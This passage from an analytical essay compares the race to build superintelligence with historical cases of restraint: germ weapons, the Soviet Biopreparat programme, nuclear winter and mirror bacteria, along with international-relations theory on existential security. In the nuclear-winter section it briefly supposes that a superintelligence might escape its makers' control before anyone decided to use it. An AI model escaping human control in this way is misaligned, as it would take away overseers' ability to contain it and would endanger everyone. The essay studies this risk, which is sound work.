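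Restraint seems to have been the dominant strategy for the United States, but mainly because it had little to gain from germ weapons. Germs act slowly, and their effects depend on the weather. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said privately that America would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. American advisers also worried that further work would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The main concern was probably not an epidemic spreading back to America, because many of the germs in the American arsenal, such as anthrax, do not spread easily from person to person. Nixon's public warning is therefore weak evidence of how much the fear of self-harm mattered.

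The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state can accept such a treaty if it would give up the weapons whatever its rivals did. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly enlarged its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Many worked for Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, and the programme's scientists prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989.

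Smallpox is highly contagious, so anyone who planned to use it must have expected vaccines or distance to protect their own side, or thought that in an all-out war such protection would no longer matter. There is little direct evidence of what Soviet leaders believed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon had ended the American programme. If Soviet leaders thought the same, they may have been in an assurance game without trust. But they resisted inspections that could have tested that suspicion, which is easier to explain if they wanted an advantage.

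In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat and later moved production to Kazakhstan. Although their own weapon had killed their citizens, they seem to have treated the accident as a fault in one factory. This gives some reason to doubt that a serious AI accident would frighten governments into stopping, although the anthrax never threatened the survival of the Soviet state.

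The two countries ended up in the lopsided position described earlier, in which one state holds back and a more confident one builds. The United States could withstand being deceived because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so D in the small model was low. If a superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, as advocates of racing expect, a state that honoured an unpoliced ban would have no such protection.

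### Nuclear winter

A nuclear attack on cities would start enormous fires. In the early 1980s, scientists suggested that smoke from these fires could rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight around the world, and cause freezing temperatures and famine. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who helped make the best-known early calculations, argued that a large first strike might be suicidal even if the victim never fired back.

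In ordinary deterrence, an attacker can hope to escape retaliation by destroying the enemy's missiles before launch, but this would not let it escape the smoke from its own attack. The prospect of nuclear winter therefore lowers T, the payoff from acting alone, whatever the victim does. A government certain of ruinous cooling would have no reason to strike first, just as nobody in the small model has a reason to build superintelligence when p is 100%.

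But scientists have never agreed how severe the cooling after a nuclear war would be. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more detailed climate model and found a much milder effect, which people came to call nuclear autumn. More recent models again give severe results if enough soot reaches the upper atmosphere. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than five billion people could die of hunger after a war between the United States and Russia. But in 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos laboratory found that a war between India and Pakistan would send up far less soot than earlier studies assumed and have little effect on the climate.

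The soot from a nuclear war is hard to estimate because nobody has observed a modern city burning in one. According to an August 2026 episode of the podcast Fire Science Show, researchers have to guess how much burnable material a city contains, how modern plastics burn, and what happens when fires run short of air or windows break. Small laboratory fires with plenty of air can give misleading soot figures. Researchers can partly check the climate models against wildfires and volcanic eruptions. Ord considers human extinction from a nuclear winter a real possibility.

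The evidence that research on nuclear winter changed policy is mixed. In a 1985 interview, President Reagan said that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war could end without a victor because it would wipe out the Earth as we know it. The same year, the Pentagon told Congress that the science was uncertain and that the findings supported its existing policies of deterrence and missile defence. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act.

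The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. Gorbachev cited the fear of nuclear winter only long after the event, and he also had economic and political reasons to end the arms race. The United States and Russia still have enough weapons to cause a nuclear winter if the more severe models are right. If that fear had been the main reason for the cuts, they would probably have gone further.

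Ellsberg told 80,000 Hours that, as far as anyone knew, the Pentagon had never realistically studied what the smoke would do, because it did not want to know. The Pentagon did fund research on nuclear winter in the 1980s, but it may not have applied the results to its war plans. In a book extract published by the broadcaster WTTW, Ellsberg asks whether any national interest could justify the power to destroy everyone, and says that to his knowledge nobody has addressed the question. If he is right, the planners left a gap like the one in the British railway memorandum of 1903.

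Nuclear winter also differs from loss of control because it would happen only if the weapons were used. A government that was sure a first strike would be suicidal could still keep thousands of warheads to deter its enemies. It could not keep a superintelligence in reserve as safely, because the system might escape before anyone decided to use it.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody has made one, but chemists can make some mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

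In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. The bacteria might also resist the viruses and other natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check. If they escaped and spread, people might have no way to stop them. The scientists thought it would take at least a decade to create them, and recommended that nobody try unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

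Some of the scientists who warned about mirror cells had been working towards making them, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up that research. Scientists and funders met in 2025 to discuss how to prevent the danger, and no laboratory announced an attempt to build a mirror bacterium that year.

The researchers who could have built a living mirror cell had little reason to go ahead. Chemists can make mirror drugs without one, and a laboratory that stopped lost only a line of research. Even a government would find it hard to use a weapon that might destroy its own crops and people. If V, the gain from going first, is 0.01 and the loss from a catastrophe is 10, building alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of escape is above 0.1%. Restraint was probably the dominant strategy for nearly all of these researchers, so they did not need to trust one another. A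 group that wanted a catastrophe would be an exception.

The scientists also warned of the danger before any company or ministry had invested heavily, whereas AI companies have already spent vast sums and have more than a billion users.

Where to stop is more controversial. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the cellular machine that makes proteins, could produce useful drugs but would also be a step towards a mirror cell. Some scientists want to stop before building a mirror ribosome, while others object to limits on molecules that are still far from being alive. People agree more readily about the mirror cell itself, which offers less benefit than the ribosome. AI developers face a harder version of this problem, because each more capable model is valuable in itself.

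### Fear of the danger and fear of a rival

Scholars of international relations have asked why governments do so little about threats to everyone. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, proposed making humanity's survival a central aim of security policy, partly through mutual restraint. Sears also drew on securitisation theory, which holds that leaders can justify exceptional measures against something by presenting it as a threat to the survival of what people value (Hobson, 2023, *Existential security*). Leaders routinely do this for threats to the nation, and Sears's *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023) examined why great powers fail to do it for threats to humankind.

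No state can outlive humanity, so anything that threatens humanity also threatens every state. Realism, which assumes that states put survival first, should therefore predict that they will try to remove such threats. Sears concluded that states' failure to do so either counts against realism or exposes an inconsistency in it.

Katzke and Futerman accept that human extinction would be among the worst outcomes for any state, but do not think Sears's conclusion follows. A state that removes a threat to humanity may expose itself to a more likely threat from a rival, as in their example above of the United States on the verge of building a superintelligence.

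Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, sees national and existential security as intertwined, since a nuclear policy that ignores humanity's survival also undermines national survival. Lewis-Jones argues that great-power rivalry has obscured this connection and supplied intellectual reasons for deterrence, and recommends better relations between the great powers and a move towards common security.

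The early history of the bomb partly supports Katzke and Futerman. The physicist Niels Bohr proposed making the Soviet Union a partner in the atomic project to avoid an arms race. According to Ord, Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill distrusted the Soviets and blocked the plan. Soviet spies already had many of the secrets, so in hindsight the offer would have given away little.

Bethe's calculations are a better explanation than fear of a rival for why the test went ahead in July 1945. Given those calculations, most of the physicists saw no real danger of igniting the atmosphere to weigh against the test's benefits.

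Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, suggest another explanation. They studied the 1940s discussions on international control of atomic energy and the climate talks of 1987–1992. In both, policymakers tended to "eternalise" the threat, treating it as something humanity could live with indefinitely. Uchaev and Kvartalnov trace this tendency to the system of sovereign states, which leaders would have to transform if they accepted that humanity's time might be running out.

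It matters which explanation is right because leaders who fear a rival need proof that the rival will hold back too, while leaders who think humanity can live with the danger need evidence that it cannot. For superintelligence, a government might need both, and inspectors could supply only the proof that a rival will hold back.

These cases differ most from superintelligence in how much the makers stood to gain. American leaders gave up germ weapons and biologists gave up mirror bacteria when they had little to gain from either, so their restraint does not show how much fear it would take to make a government give up a decisive military advantage. The atomic bomb offered much more, but few of its makers believed it could ignite the air. A nuclear first strike comes closest to combining a large gain with a danger that leaders took seriously. No state has launched one, but the threat of retaliation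 was reason enough to hold back.
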